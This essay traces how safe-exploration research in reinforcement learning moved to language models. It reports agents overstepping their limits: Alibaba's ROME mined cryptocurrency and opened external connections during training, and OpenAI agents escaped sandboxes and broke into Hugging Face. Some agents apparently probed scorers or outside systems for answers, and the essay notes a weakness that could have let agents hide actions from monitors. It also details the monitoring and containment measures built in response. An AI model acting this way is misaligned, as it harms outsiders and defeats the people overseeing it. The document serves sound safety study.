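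Safety and reliability made up a larger share of the companies' papers (16%) than of the universities' (12%), so the companies were not neglecting safety in general. Their most influential work was on alignment and on testing, mostly before release, while research on ethics and bias came mainly from universities. Strauss and colleagues attribute the companies' choices both to commercial incentives and to a philosophy concerned with existential risk. That philosophy is close to the fear of competent misbehaviour, and counting papers cannot separate the two causes.

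Their data provide very little information about safe reinforcement learning, because most papers needed a term such as "language model", "GPT" or "transformer" in the title or abstract to be included, which would exclude most research on robots. The data are incomplete even for language models, as they lack a usable entry for the InstructGPT paper, which had about 13,000 citations.

Neither study covers who funds safe reinforcement learning, though grants could have sustained the academic field whatever researchers preferred. Delaney and colleagues give one example of public funding for work that companies neglect. A British government agency committed £59 million to a programme on AI systems with formal safety guarantees, which belongs to a category with only two company papers. Researchers in safe exploration often seek guarantees too, but this grant does not show how much money their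 field receives.

### Why simulated robots suited universities

Safety Gym gave academics a common benchmark, and by 2022 it had become one of the most popular public ones in the field, according to *Trustworthy Reinforcement Learning Against Intrinsic Vulnerabilities* (2022). OpenAI did not maintain it. In *OmniSafe*, Ji, Zhou and colleagues (2023) complained that the company had not updated the accompanying algorithms since releasing them in 2019, and that they depended on an obsolete version of the programming library TensorFlow.

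Their group at Peking University rebuilt the algorithms and the simulated worlds. In *Safety-Gymnasium*, Ji, Zhang and colleagues (2023) tested 16 algorithms in 54 environments. They emphasised that the software installs with a single command and draws its scenes twice as fast as the original on an ordinary processor. Such improvements help anyone who wants to publish a comparison of methods without a company's computing budget, but a laboratory that had moved on to language models had little reason to make them.

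Ji and colleagues acknowledged in the Safety-Gymnasium paper that developers usually train agents mostly or entirely in simulation, "where safety concerns are minimal". They repeated Ray and colleagues' 2019 forecast about the limits of simulators in almost the same words. In the four years between the two papers, academics had built a field around the danger of unsafe exploration, which most of them still had not encountered.

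Both groups could train without hurting anyone, but only the laboratories largely stopped working on safe exploration. Incentives explain this difference better than the absence of hazards does. Benchmarks and publications help to explain why academics continued, but academics may also have sincerely believed the forecast. Roboticists had particular reason to believe it, because robots tested in simulation could soon face real hazards. *safe-control-gym* (Yuan, Hall and colleagues, 2021) describes safety as crucial for using robots in the real world, and its benchmark lets researchers add simulated disturbances to a robot's controls and measurements.

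### Researchers who worked on both

The Peking group also shows how easily researchers could move to language models. In *Safe RLHF*, Dai, Pan and colleagues (2023) trained a small language model to be helpful while using a Lagrange multiplier to limit harmful answers. Six of the paper's eight authors had also co-written the OmniSafe paper, and five had co-written the Safety-Gymnasium paper (counting Josef Dai and Juntao Dai, who share an email address, as one person). The Safety-Gymnasium and Safe RLHF papers both appeared in October 2023, so the group was working on robots and language models at the same time.

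*Safe Inference-Time Alignment via Lagrangian Reward Augmentation* (2026) lists three later methods that build on Safe RLHF. One comes from *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with High-Confidence Safety Constraints* (2025), which objects that Safe RLHF "lacks formal guarantees". Researchers' preference for provable results thus carried over from work on robots to work on language models.

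At the laboratories, the two subjects overlapped even earlier. Delaney and colleagues trace RLHF to a 2017 paper, *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*. Of its six authors, Amodei and Paul Christiano also helped write the 2016 paper "Concrete Problems in AI Safety", and Leike, Miljan Martic and Shane Legg also helped write DeepMind's gridworld paper. The people who made RLHF therefore knew about safe exploration. Both ideas began as safety research on simulated agents, but only RLHF later improved a product that millions of people use.

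This comparison supports the incentive explanation, but less strongly than it first appears, because a laboratory indifferent to profit might also have chosen RLHF over safe exploration. Language models often failed to do what users asked, and RLHF solved that problem, while the problem that safe exploration addressed barely arose in training on text.

The researchers' later work mostly followed the laboratories' new interests, as Ray's did when he turned to InstructGPT. Amodei now leads Anthropic, and Strauss and colleagues cite his 2025 essay *The Urgency of Interpretability* in their account of the company's research. Leike co-led OpenAI's Superalignment team, which studied how to align much more capable systems. He joined Anthropic after OpenAI disbanded the team in 2024.

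Achiam stayed with safe exploration longest. He writes on his website, *Just Josh*, that he has "mostly worked on safe exploration in deep RL", which he did both as a doctoral student at Berkeley and at OpenAI. He later held roles outside safe exploration research, first as leader of OpenAI's mission alignment team, which the company created in 2024 to promote its goal of making artificial general intelligence benefit everyone. According to Platformer's *OpenAI disbanded its mission alignment team*, the company then moved the team's seven employees elsewhere and gave him the title of chief futurist, which he took up in February 2026.

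Four careers cannot show why people changed subjects. These people may have followed the company's priorities, or decided for themselves that language models mattered more. Their careers do suggest that ignorance of the other field was not the obstacle. Barriers between communities also explain little. Strauss and colleagues found surprisingly little joint authorship between companies and universities, but noted that experts constantly move between them. The 2016 list was a collaboration between Google, OpenAI, Stanford and Berkeley, as Olah announced at the time. In 2019, ICLR's *Safe Machine Learning* workshop aimed to bring together researchers in reinforcement learning, formal verification and value alignment.

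### Two fatal crashes

Companies developing self-driving cars faced both commercial incentives and real hazards. In *Concrete Problems in AI Safety, Revisited*, Raji and Dobbe (2024) use two of these companies' accidents to test the 2016 account of safe exploration. Tesla collects data from its customers' cars to train new models, and Uber hired drivers to log thousands of miles in test vehicles. Both companies exposed pedestrians and other drivers to danger while gathering the data.

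In May 2016 a Tesla on Autopilot crashed in Florida and killed its driver after the system failed to distinguish the white side of a lorry from the sky. In March 2018 an Uber test car killed a woman in Tempe, Arizona. Its software had not identified her as a pedestrian because she was crossing away from a crosswalk.

Both cars relied on human intervention, one of the standard methods of safe exploration. American transport safety investigators concentrated on why that intervention had failed. Uber's operator was looking at a phone. Managers could review operators' behaviour afterwards but rarely did, and the investigators blamed the company's "inadequate safety culture". The Tesla driver could have overridden the car at any moment but had come to rely on it too much, and the car's steering-wheel check on his attention did not work well enough.

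Raji and Dobbe conclude that the vocabulary of "Concrete Problems in AI Safety" (2016) misses much of how deployed systems fail. The paper traces failures to the objective or to what the agent has learned, while these investigators found the causes in supervision, management and the design of the controls. Raji and Dobbe make similar criticisms of two other problems in the paper, negative side effects and scalable oversight. They want researchers to start from real accidents, consider mistakes in engineering practice, and let the people a system affects help decide what counts as safe.

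Their cases fit safe exploration imperfectly. The companies were collecting data for later training, and neither car was taking an uncertain action to learn from it. Two accidents chosen as illustrations also cannot show how often bad management is to blame. Still, a better exploration algorithm would probably not have saved either victim. A penalty for hitting pedestrians, or a shield that blocks dangerous manoeuvres, cannot help if the car does not recognise the pedestrian.

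The crashes also complicate the claim that hazards give companies a reason to invest in safety. Uber and Tesla had strong reasons to avoid deaths, but they also wanted driving data and advertised how much they collected. The measure that failed at Uber was routine supervision of its own staff. Researchers can rarely publish that kind of work, so university incentives don't reliably produce it, and Uber's failure suggests that commercial incentives don't either.

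### Incentives as cause or consequence

A company's research incentives depend on what it has already decided to build. OpenAI had a commercial reason to improve RLHF because it sold language models. Between releasing Safety Gym in 2019 and InstructGPT in 2022, it changed both its main systems and its business, so its history does not show which change turned its researchers away from safe exploration.

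The Peking group offers a cleaner comparison because its members stayed at a university when they added language models to their work on robots, and they used constrained learning for both. OpenAI had already developed constrained algorithms and applied RLHF to language models, yet Dai and colleagues in the Peking group believed they were the first to combine constrained learning with RLHF. If they were right, the type of system does not wholly determine which methods researchers try, and academic habits and rewards may have made a difference. But this is one group, and its reasons for the choice are unknown. It also used constraints to make a model's answers less harmful rather than to prevent accidents during training.

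Agent training provides a better test because it can reintroduce hazards without changing who employs the researchers. If safe exploration was neglected mainly because hazards were absent, laboratories should return to it once their training can affect outsiders. If incentives matter independently, laboratories may protect their own systems but publish only what helps them with customers or regulators. University researchers would then struggle to fill the gap because, as Strauss and colleagues point out, only the companies have access to most of the records and incident reports needed for the research.

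## What happened once language models were trained by acting?

Developers now use reinforcement learning to teach language models to run commands, edit files and use websites. A model's attempts during this training can affect other computers. Agent training therefore tests whether safe exploration was neglected because earlier training lacked such hazards.

AI companies turned their attention to harm during training in 2026, and OpenAI paused its most advanced training twice. But they treated it mainly as a problem of security and monitoring, and did not publicly adopt the algorithms that safe exploration researchers had developed. The shift to training models by acting may not explain this response, because models also became much better at breaking into computers over the same period, and that alone might have prompted it.

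### How a model learns to use tools

In *Let It Flow* (2025), a team affiliated with the Chinese company Alibaba describes how it trained ROME, an agent for programming and similar work. In each round of training, the model receives a task and writes a command. A program runs the command and returns the result, such as a list of files or an error message, and the model writes its next command. An attempt may take many such turns. Another program then scores the whole attempt, for example by testing the code the model has written, and the training algorithm adjusts the model before the next round.

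Many developers turn the scores into updates with a method called Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO). The model attempts the same task several times, and the algorithm calculates how much better or worse each attempt was than the others:

A_i = (r_i − mean(r)) / sd(r)

Here r_i is the reward for attempt i, and A_i is its advantage. Suppose a model attempts a programming task eight times. Two attempts pass the tests and earn 1, and six fail and earn 0. The average reward is 0.25 and the standard deviation is about 0.43, so each success has an advantage of about 1.73 and each failure about −0.58. The update makes every command in the successful attempts more likely and every command in the failed ones less likely.

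If a successful attempt included a needless connection to another computer, this update would reinforce the connection too. Over many tasks, a useless habit should receive no reinforcement on average, but it may persist for a while. The ROME team used a finer method that assigns credit to chunks of the interaction.

Developers can't avoid these trials by using another model's. Verma (2026) explains in *Practical Lessons from Reinforcement Learning Post-Training* that recorded attempts by a different model are suitable for supervised fine-tuning and preference training, but not for GRPO. GRPO compares how likely the current model and a slightly older version of it are to write the same commands, and the comparison only makes sense if the older version wrote them.

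A model trained by acting also has to act many times. The ROME team trained its model on more than a million recorded attempts. The team cites research finding that producing attempts typically accounts for about 70% of the cost of reinforcement learning on language models.

### Keeping the trials harmless

The usual precaution is a sandbox, an isolated computing environment that is supposed to stop a model's actions from affecting anything outside it. The ROME team built a system that can run tens of thousands of sandboxes at once, each with its own task and restrictions on network access. If the model crashes a sandbox or deletes its files, the damage should stay there, and the system can start a fresh copy.

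The team also built imitations of services that the model might later use. One was an online shop based on real product catalogues, where the model could search, compare specifications and place simulated orders. Others imitated file systems and billing systems. Each was a small program that stored the current state, such as a customer's account, and offered functions the model could call as tools. Other language models played the users. At the end of an episode, a program could check whether the model had ordered a product with the right attributes.

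A simulator only approximates physical properties such as the friction of a floor, but a command run in a sandbox does much the same thing as it would on any similar computer. Developers of software agents have therefore avoided much of the real-world training that OpenAI's researchers forecast when they released Safety Gym. Cursor's training on live users is an exception.

Verma says developers must never train an agent on a live website where its actions have real effects. They must instead use a copy of the site, with mock services or in a mode that simulates actions without carrying them out. "An RL agent's entire job is to explore," Verma writes, and that includes trying actions nobody anticipated, so an agent connected to a working delete button might press it ten thousand times overnight.

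Verma gives an agent access to the real world in steps. The agent learns first from recorded attempts, then from its own attempts in a sandbox, and then goes through a dry run. Only the finished agent works on the live site, with limits on the scope and rate of its actions and a person to confirm risky ones. Before reinforcement learning begins, Verma also trains the agent to prefer actions that a safety checker has approved. Otherwise, the agent may learn to drop a safeguard to complete slightly more tasks.

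Verma's rule addresses harm during learning as directly as anything in the safe exploration literature, but it requires careful engineering rather than a new algorithm. Jiang and colleagues likewise recommend sandboxes in their survey of agent training, and list unsafe exploration as something developers should measure.

Jiang and colleagues also recommend testing safety at regular intervals during training and plotting the results alongside task performance, because reinforcement learning aimed at better reasoning can temporarily weaken a model's safeguards before partly restoring them. A test of the finished model would miss this period of weakness, which is more dangerous if the model can also run code. OpenAI's researchers had similar reasons in 2019 for counting a robot's unsafe steps throughout training.

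### Unrequested network traffic from ROME

The first sign that the ROME team's sandboxes had failed was a burst of security violations from its training servers, which Alibaba Cloud's firewall reported early one morning. The violations included attempts to reach internal network resources and traffic that looked like cryptocurrency mining. The team first treated them as an ordinary security problem, such as a faulty network setting or an outside attack, but the violations kept recurring over several training runs, in no clear pattern.

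The team then compared the alert times with its training records. The suspicious traffic consistently coincided with episodes in which the model was using tools and running code, and the logs showed that the model had started these actions itself. In one case, it had opened a connection to a computer outside the company's network. It had also used processors meant for training to mine cryptocurrency. The prompts contained no instructions to do either, and the tasks did not require them.

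These actions were a hazard during training because they raised the team's costs and exposed it to legal risk. They happened despite a system designed to restrict each sandbox's network access. The firewall detected the problem, which had not shown up in the training curves.

The cause is less clear. The team describes the behaviour as an instrumental side effect of using tools under reinforcement learning, which suggests that the behaviour helped the model pursue its goal. But mining cryptocurrency would not help a model pass tests on its code. The model may instead have imitated something from its earlier training, or an update may have reinforced useless actions that happened to accompany successful ones. The account comes from the model's own developers, who don't test these possibilities or say how often the violations occurred.

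In response, the team searched the logs of its entire dataset for similar behaviour and sorted the problems it found into three groups. "Safety and security" covered harmful actions and vulnerability to malicious instructions. "Controllability" covered staying within the limits people had set, including not taking irreversible actions without explicit permission. "Trustworthiness" covered being open about what the model was doing.

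The team then created new training tasks in which the model could come across a tempting shortcut, such as changing a protected system file to finish a code-editing task. The team produced example solutions that avoided such shortcuts, for use in both supervised fine-tuning and reinforcement learning, and called for more research on the problem.

This treats the incident as evidence that the model had not learned to behave safely. Better training data may fix that, but until the model has learned from it, the team still depends on the sandbox and the firewall.

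### The incidents of 2026

AI companies disclosed several more serious incidents in 2026. Most happened during evaluation, when developers measure what a model can do. A model doesn't normally learn from an evaluation, so these incidents were not part of trial-and-error learning.

The table sorts the incidents by stage of development. It draws on Business Standard's *OpenAI resumes training AI, blocks internet access over security risks*, ETV Bharat's *After A String Of Rogue AI Incidents* (2026), Axios' *OpenAI's Astra model delay spotlights AI scaling risks* (2026), The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026) and *OpenAI Cuts Off Frontier AI Models From Live Internet*. The entry on Anthropic also uses Anadolu Agency's *Anthropic says Claude models breached 3 organizations during cybersecurity tests* (July 2026).

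| Stage | What happened | Source |
|---|---|---|
| Training | On 20 September an OpenAI agent gained access to the internet and reached another company's chatbot | Business Standard, ETV Bharat |
| Evaluation | In July OpenAI agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models | Business Standard |
| Evaluation | Anthropic's models broke into three organisations' systems | Anadolu Agency |
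| Evaluation | Meta reported sandbox escapes in its own tests | Axios |
| Evaluation | The UK AI Security Institute recorded 19 unsanctioned actions by Anthropic and OpenAI models | Axios |
| Internal deployment | Reviewers found a weakness that OpenAI's agents could have used to keep hundreds of actions from being monitored | The Straits Times |
| Not stated | OpenAI agents reportedly hacked an Australian government website and hijacked a German-language site | *OpenAI Cuts Off Frontier AI Models From Live Internet* |

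The internal deployment entry describes a vulnerability rather than an incident. METR and Redwood Research, two AI safety organisations, found it during a trial review of OpenAI's systems. OpenAI told them it had fixed all the vulnerabilities affecting its production safeguards, but the two organisations had not verified this.

OpenAI had lowered the usual safeguards in the July evaluation because it wanted to measure how well the agents could hack and expected the sandbox to contain them. According to The Next Web's *OpenAI is slowing down its next model over ‘critical’ cyber risk*, OpenAI's agents escaped their test environments at least three times in three weeks.

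OpenAI later reported that the agents' activity had caused an outage in one of its internal services by 4 July. The company opened a security incident the next day, made repairs and resumed the evaluations. The attack on Hugging Face took place between 11 and 13 July. In its technical report, OpenAI acknowledged that some early signals could have triggered an earlier response.

The September incident caused far less damage, as far as is known, but it happened during training. OpenAI had already replaced the live web with an offline copy for training its most advanced models, but the agent got outside that copy. This is the clearest case from a leading laboratory of a model reaching the outside world without permission during training.

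It may not be the only one. InfoCom's *Η OpenAI θα εκπαιδεύει τα προηγμένα μοντέλα της χωρίς πρόσβαση στο διαδίκτυο* (2026) refers to press reports that models had been breaking into outside systems for months to look for answers to training tasks. By October OpenAI had told more than 100 organisations about unauthorised activity by its agents. If much of this happened in training, the balance of the table would change.

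### Pauses and monitoring

Immediately after the Hugging Face attack, OpenAI stopped its most advanced models from running in its research clusters if they could execute code or use tools with access to the internet. It then examined each kind of work separately before deciding whether to resume it.

On 18 August, OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) announced a two-week pause in reinforcement learning on the latest models intended for release. The company was also holding back its largest planned reinforcement learning run while it tested smaller ones. It started that run on 28 August, according to its September post *Path to Astra*.

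Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026) described the pause as the first time OpenAI had stopped parts of its development over safety. The company told reporters that its new safeguards were not a direct reaction to the attack. It had also found that an unreleased model, Astra, might have reached the "Critical" level of hacking ability, and its policy required a pause at that level. Many projects involving Astra were still on hold, according to Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026).

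On 19 August, Anthropic claimed that its safeguards prevented the kind of behaviour that might require a pause like OpenAI's, as Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026) reported. On 31 August, in *Improving our alignment and security efforts*, Anthropic disclosed that it had halted external hacking evaluations and paused its higher-risk reinforcement learning environments for several weeks. Both companies had therefore interrupted training because of what models might do during it, a concern that safe exploration researchers had long given as a reason for their field.

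OpenAI's new safeguards included much closer monitoring. Before the attack, OpenAI had mainly monitored the training and internal use of its most advanced models, and had not covered every evaluation or training run in which a model used tools. It now requires monitoring for all reinforcement learning and evaluation with tools by models at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol, which preceded Astra. Detectors examine the model's internal activity at every token and pass anything suspicious to more powerful automated investigators. OpenAI estimates that this increases the computing needed to run the monitored models by about 20%.

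This resembles human intervention in safe exploration, but it is slower. OpenAI aims to send an alert within 30 minutes of the system identifying a concern. If the alert involves a likely breach of a critical security boundary, staff have another 30 minutes to establish that it is false before they are expected to pause the activity. An hour could pass before anyone stops the agent. If an episode takes five minutes, 10,000 sandboxes could complete 120,000 episodes in that time. Until somebody reacts, the company depends on the sandbox to contain the agent.

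### Training without the internet

OpenAI paused its most advanced training again after the incident on 20 September. On 28 September, its paper *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* argued that developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any reinforcement learning run at the frontier. Ideally, the documentation would be a safety case, an organised argument, backed by evidence, that the risks are acceptable. Aviation and nuclear power already use safety cases, but OpenAI called them an aspiration for AI and acknowledged that making them as rigorous would be difficult.

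A safety case for training requires the developer to justify the risks of the learning process itself, whereas the usual practice is to test a model before release. The proposal leaves the developer to gather evidence and decide whether that evidence is good enough, without the numerical limit on harm that constrained reinforcement learning would set.

OpenAI resumed reinforcement learning on its most advanced models on 1 October, 11 days after pausing it, according to Asianet Newsable's *OpenAI Resumes Advanced AI Training Following Security Strengthenings*. During the pause, the company had teams of its own agents search for ways out of the training environment. They found previously unknown software vulnerabilities and ways to communicate between tasks that should have been separate. OpenAI said the teams had found no route to the internet that agents could trivially exploit while hiding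 it from the monitors. The company added this kind of testing to the safety cases it uses to decide whether training can go ahead.

OpenAI's *Securing our frontier model training environment*, published on 23 October, described the "offline world" in which the company's models now learn. They can still use browsers, applications and code, but the web pages are stored copies. OpenAI considers the live internet unnecessary for training and most evaluation, according to Engadget's *OpenAI says it's cutting off internet access for frontier model training*, and intends to keep training offline until its safeguards are good enough for wider access. Anthropic had begun to limit its newest models' access to the live internet two weeks earlier, InfoCom reported.

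OpenAI thus moved from the live web to a copy of it because the real world had become too risky, the opposite of the move its researchers had forecast in 2019. WebGPT could use only a few commands on the live web. The newer models can take many more actions, but OpenAI tries to stop those actions from affecting anyone.

An anonymous OpenAI security engineer cited by InfoCom explained that isolation is difficult because training requires access to many tools and resources, and thousands of researchers build and change the environments. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI researcher, considered the stricter measure of physically disconnecting data centres from the internet. He thought it would mean stationing research teams there, and doubted that the benefit would justify the burden for a company acting alone.

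Even an offline environment needs some connections. OpenAI had kept a few for tasks such as logging and checking users' identities, and its testing agents found vulnerabilities in almost every service that provided one. The company fixed the vulnerabilities, but the result shows how hard it is to verify a sandbox when the model inside is an expert at finding flaws. Researchers who tested simulated robots in Safety Gym did not have to consider whether a robot would escape from the simulator.

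By November OpenAI had set out different safeguards for each stage of development. It explained in *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) that it relies more on sandboxes and monitoring during training, because it is less certain at that stage that the model is aligned. A model must pass one safety review before employees can use it and another before release to customers. With each stage the model gains more access, and OpenAI relies more on its good behaviour.

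### Were these failures of exploration?

About 700 of some 1,200 agents joined the attack on Hugging Face. The attack doesn't fit the 2016 account of safe exploration, because it took place in an evaluation and the agents were not harming anyone out of ignorance. They were exploring only in the sense Rohin Shah described in 2019, gathering information to succeed at their current task. METR (August 2026) concluded in its *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* that they seemed mainly to be trying to understand how the evaluation's scorer worked.

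The agents' attack on another company was competent misbehaviour. It was also a security failure, because the sandbox should have contained the agents whatever they were trying to do. More careful exploration would have helped only if the agents had recognised the attack as something to avoid.

The September incident is easier to classify as a failure of exploration, because the model was still in training when it took an action that affected a system outside the company. The known effect was slight. But the model had found and used a flaw, so the harm came from skill rather than from a clumsy accident.

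ROME is harder to classify. Its actions during reinforcement learning were technically skilful, but nobody has shown that they served a goal, and they might have been accidental by-products of training. All three incidents could have harmed outsiders, and better containment would have helped in each case. A company that has to respond quickly can improve its sandbox before it knows why the model misbehaved.

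### Constrained reinforcement learning

None of the published responses to these incidents uses constrained reinforcement learning. The ROME team changed its training data. OpenAI promised in August to build better reward models that detect and discourage unsafe behaviour, and to train more on situations where a model could harm external systems. OpenAI's approach is closer to subtracting a penalty from the reward than to setting a separate limit on harm. The companies may have tried constrained methods privately.

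These methods would have been poorly suited to the worst incidents. Suppose one training episode in 100,000 involves an attack on an outside company, and the algorithm updates the model after every 1,000 episodes. About 99% of updates would then contain no attack, so a Lagrange multiplier enforcing a limit of zero attacks would not change. A run of a million episodes would contain about ten attacks. Each would raise the attack rate in its batch to 0.001, and with a step size of 0.01 the multiplier would rise by 0.00001. After all ten attacks, a penalty that began at zero would have reached only 0.0001, far too small to discourage attacks. The designer could begin with a huge penalty instead, but the model would still encounter it too rarely to learn much, and ten companies would already have been attacked.

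Defining the cost function would also have been a problem. The ROME team could have counted each firewall alert as a cost, but only after discovering that its model might trigger one.

Constraints look more promising for common, minor harms, such as needlessly deleting files or changing settings unrelated to the task. A model could do these things thousands of times in a sandbox without hurting anyone, which would give the algorithm plenty of violations to learn from. The trained model might then be more careful on a real computer. Constrained learning would complement the sandbox, which protects outsiders during training but doesn't teach the model caution.

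Research on agents has mostly pursued goals other than safe exploration. *Tool-Aware Optimization with Entropy Guidance for Efficient Agentic Reinforcement Learning* (2026) treats too little exploration as the problem, while *Learning When to Act or Refuse* (2026) combines safety and usefulness in a single reward. According to *Small agents should know what their tools do* (2026), researchers have mostly studied the side effects and reversibility of language model agents' actions during evaluation, after training has ended.

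## Did work on safe exploration continue under other names?

Researchers may have continued work on safe exploration under other names, but very few of their recent papers on language models pursue its original aim, which was to limit the harm a model does while it is learning. Since 2023 they have published many papers on limiting harmful answers, blocking irreversible actions, and how exploration shapes a model's behaviour. Several of these papers borrow their mathematics or test environments from the safe exploration literature.

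### Safe RLHF

The most direct borrowing is Safe RLHF, in which Dai and colleagues at Peking University applied constrained reinforcement learning to a chatbot. Ordinary RLHF gives each answer a single score for both helpfulness and harmlessness, which often conflict. If a user asks how to become a serial killer, a full answer is more helpful than a refusal but much more harmful.

Dai and colleagues therefore asked crowdworkers to judge helpfulness and harmlessness separately. The workers checked each answer against 14 categories of harm and marked it safe only if it posed no risk in any of them. They then ranked pairs of answers twice, once for each quality. They agreed with each other on 69% of the helpfulness judgements and 67% of the safety judgements, compared with 62% when they had to give one overall preference.

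The researchers trained a reward model on the helpfulness rankings, much as OpenAI had done for InstructGPT. They trained a separate cost model, C, on the harmlessness rankings and the safety labels. For a pair in which answer w is more harmful than answer l, the cost model's loss is

−log σ(C_w − C_l) − log σ(s_w C_w) − log σ(s_l C_l)

where σ(x) = 1/(1 + exp(−x)), and s is +1 for an answer that the workers marked harmful and −1 for a safe one. The first term teaches the model to give the more harmful answer a higher cost. The other two push harmful answers above zero and safe answers below it. An answer with a cost of 2 then has a predicted 88% chance of being harmful, and one with a cost of −2 has a 12% chance.

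Ideally, the chatbot would maximise its reward while keeping the cost of every possible answer at or below zero. Dai and colleagues considered this too difficult to guarantee with reinforcement learning, so they limited the average instead:

maximise E[R] subject to E[C] + d ≤ 0

Here R is the reward model's score, and the researchers choose d to make the limit stricter or looser. They enforced the limit with the same kind of adjustable penalty, λ, that researchers had used for simulated robots:

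L = E[R] − λ (E[C] + d), with λ ≥ 0

*Enhancing Safety in Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback via Rectified Policy Optimization* (2024) identifies the algorithm used in Safe RLHF as PPO-Lagrangian and credits it to Ray and colleagues, who had tested it in Safety Gym. *Certifiable Safe RLHF* (2025) describes Safe RLHF as a constrained reinforcement learning problem.

The limit on the average cost is looser here than it was for robots. The cost model gives safe answers negative scores, which can cancel out the positive scores of unsafe ones, whereas the cost of a step in Safety Gym was never negative. If d is zero, nineteen answers with a cost of −1 offset one extremely harmful answer with a cost of 19, so the average is zero and the constraint is satisfied.

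Dai and colleagues started from Alpaca-7B, a small open model that gave harmful answers to 53% of their test prompts, and trained it for three rounds. In each round the current model wrote three to six answers to every prompt, crowdworkers labelled them, and the researchers trained new reward and cost models before fine-tuning the model. After the third round, 2.45% of its answers were harmful. Human judges also compared the models' answers, and the final model gained 364 Elo points for helpfulness and 238 for harmlessness. On the scale used in chess, those gains correspond to beating the original model about 89% and 80% of the time.

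The adjustable penalty also did better than a fixed one. The group tried seven fixed weights between 0.01 and 100, with GPT-4 as the judge. Very high and very low weights sacrificed one aim to the other, and even the moderate weights of 1 and 2 did worse than Safe RLHF. OpenAI had predicted this difficulty in 2019, using the example of fining a self-driving car for collisions.

The procedure did nothing to keep harm low during the three rounds. Once the model could handle most of the original prompts, the researchers attacked it by hand to find new ones that still produced harmful answers, and added those to the training set. This is sensible for text, because a harmful answer produced in training does little damage and provides useful data for training the cost model, whereas doing the same with a robot would mean searching for new ways to make it hit people.

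Any harm during training fell on the crowdworkers, who had to read the answers. Dai and colleagues report that the workers earned an average of $7.02 to $9.09 an hour and had regular meetings intended to reduce stress. The constraint protects the chatbot's eventual users. *Safe RLHF-V* (2025) applies the same method to models that work with images as well as text, and its constraint also protects eventual users.

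### SafeDPO

Some later methods stopped exploring altogether. Kim, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *SafeDPO*, went back to the strict version of the problem, in which the model must never give an unsafe answer. Their derivation starts from the formula for the best policy under a KL penalty. If every unsafe answer has a reward of minus infinity, the formula becomes

π\*(y) = π0(y) exp(r(y)/β) / Z if y is safe, and 0 if it is not

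The best policy thus removes unsafe answers and divides their probability among the safe ones. This requires the starting model to have some minimum chance of answering each prompt safely, and a simple refusal can count as a safe answer.

Nobody can compute this policy directly for a language model. Kim and colleagues showed that a developer can aim for it by editing an existing dataset of ranked answers. The developer keeps a pair if the preferred answer is safe, swaps the ranking if only the other answer is safe, and discards the pair if both are unsafe. The developer then trains the model on the edited pairs with direct preference optimisation (DPO). Kim and colleagues proved that, under mild assumptions, this training has the same best solution as the strict problem.

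DPO's updates become weaker as the model comes to favour the right answer, so they also added a margin, Δ, to keep the updates strong. If the safe answer is ahead by 2 on DPO's scale, the next update has only about 12% of its full strength. With a margin of 10, it would have almost all of it. Safety stayed high for every margin they tried between 0 and 20, but a margin of 50 made the model less helpful.

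The SafeDPO paper used XSTest, a set of 200 unsafe prompts and 250 safe ones, to test whether the method made models too cautious. Some of the safe prompts, such as a question about killing someone in a video game, only sound dangerous.

| Training method | Harmless answers to unsafe prompts | Full or partial refusals of safe prompts |
|---|---|---|
| DPO for helpfulness only | 14.5% | 0% |
| DPO without pairs whose preferred answer is unsafe | 26.5% | 0.4% |
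| Safe RLHF | 84.5% | 3.2% |
| SafeDPO | 100% | 12.4% |

SafeDPO prevented every harmful answer in this test but refused almost four times as many safe requests as Safe RLHF. On the main test set, however, a cost model judged about 3% of SafeDPO's answers to be unsafe. The theorem applies to the ideal policy, which a trained network only approximates. Human raters gave the two methods similar safety scores, 0.943 for SafeDPO and 0.932 for Safe RLHF. Both scored about 0.5 for helpfulness, well below the 0.868 of the model they started from.

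Like ordinary DPO, SafeDPO involves no exploration, so it cannot cause harm by exploring. The model learns from about 27,000 entries in a dataset released by the Peking group. *Safe Inference-Time Alignment via Lagrangian Reward Augmentation* presents a method that balances reward against cost while the model is answering a user, without retraining the base model.

### Rare but severe answers

An average can hide a rare disaster, so the 2016 paper had suggested optimising performance in bad outcomes. *Constrained Language Model Policy Optimization via Risk-aware Stepwise Alignment* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2025) applied that idea to language models. One of its measures is the conditional value at risk, the average over the worst few outcomes. Suppose 99 answers have a harm score of 0 and one has a score of 50. The average score is 0.5, but the average of the worst five is 10. A limit of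 1 on the overall average would allow these answers, while the same limit on the conditional value at risk would rule them out.

Zhang and colleagues applied the measure at every token, so that the model accounts for how badly the rest of an answer could turn out. They trained first for helpfulness and then for safety, using the same Peking dataset as Kim and colleagues. They chose not to adjust λ during training, because a language model's answers vary so much that the cost estimates are noisy and the adjustments become unstable.

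They tested the method on R-Judge, a set of 569 conversations covering 27 kinds of risk. Their starting model, Llama-3-8B-Instruct, detected 64% of the harmful cases and correctly passed 40% of the harmless ones. The version trained with conditional value at risk detected 81% and passed 49%. SACPO, an earlier method that also trains in two stages, detected 83% but passed only 23%.

These results show better judgement about risk, but a model can judge risk well and still occasionally give a harmful answer. Zhang and colleagues tested the models' own answers on 83 prompts designed to provoke harmful ones. A model that fails once in 1,000 answers has only about an 8% chance of failing at least once in 83, so the test was far too small to show that the rarest failures had become less common.

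Like the theorists of irreversible errors, Zhang and colleagues worried about improbable disasters, but in the finished model's answers, and they trained the model on a fixed dataset. Constrained optimisation had moved from robots to language models without the requirement to stay within the limit throughout training.

### Actions that nobody can undo

Reversibility has a longer history in reinforcement learning. *POLAR* (Kang, Cho and colleagues, 2026) traces it through several methods for learning whether an agent can recover from an action. One method, from 2017, estimated whether the agent could return to its starting state. In this early work reversibility protected the learning process, because an agent that can reset itself can keep practising.

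Researchers working on language models first used related ideas in testing. ToolEmu (2024), which Kang and colleagues cite, emulates the tools an agent calls so that researchers can look for risky actions before the agent has access to real tools. ToolEmu was for testing, but a developer could also train an agent with emulated tools, as the ROME team did with its imitation shop.

Two systems from late 2026 check actions when the agent is about to take them. POLAR, the system that Kang and colleagues built, relies on a person to record how each tool's effects can be reversed. It uses these records to look for a sequence of steps that would undo the proposed action, and gives each step a score:

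| How the action can be reversed | Score |
|---|---|
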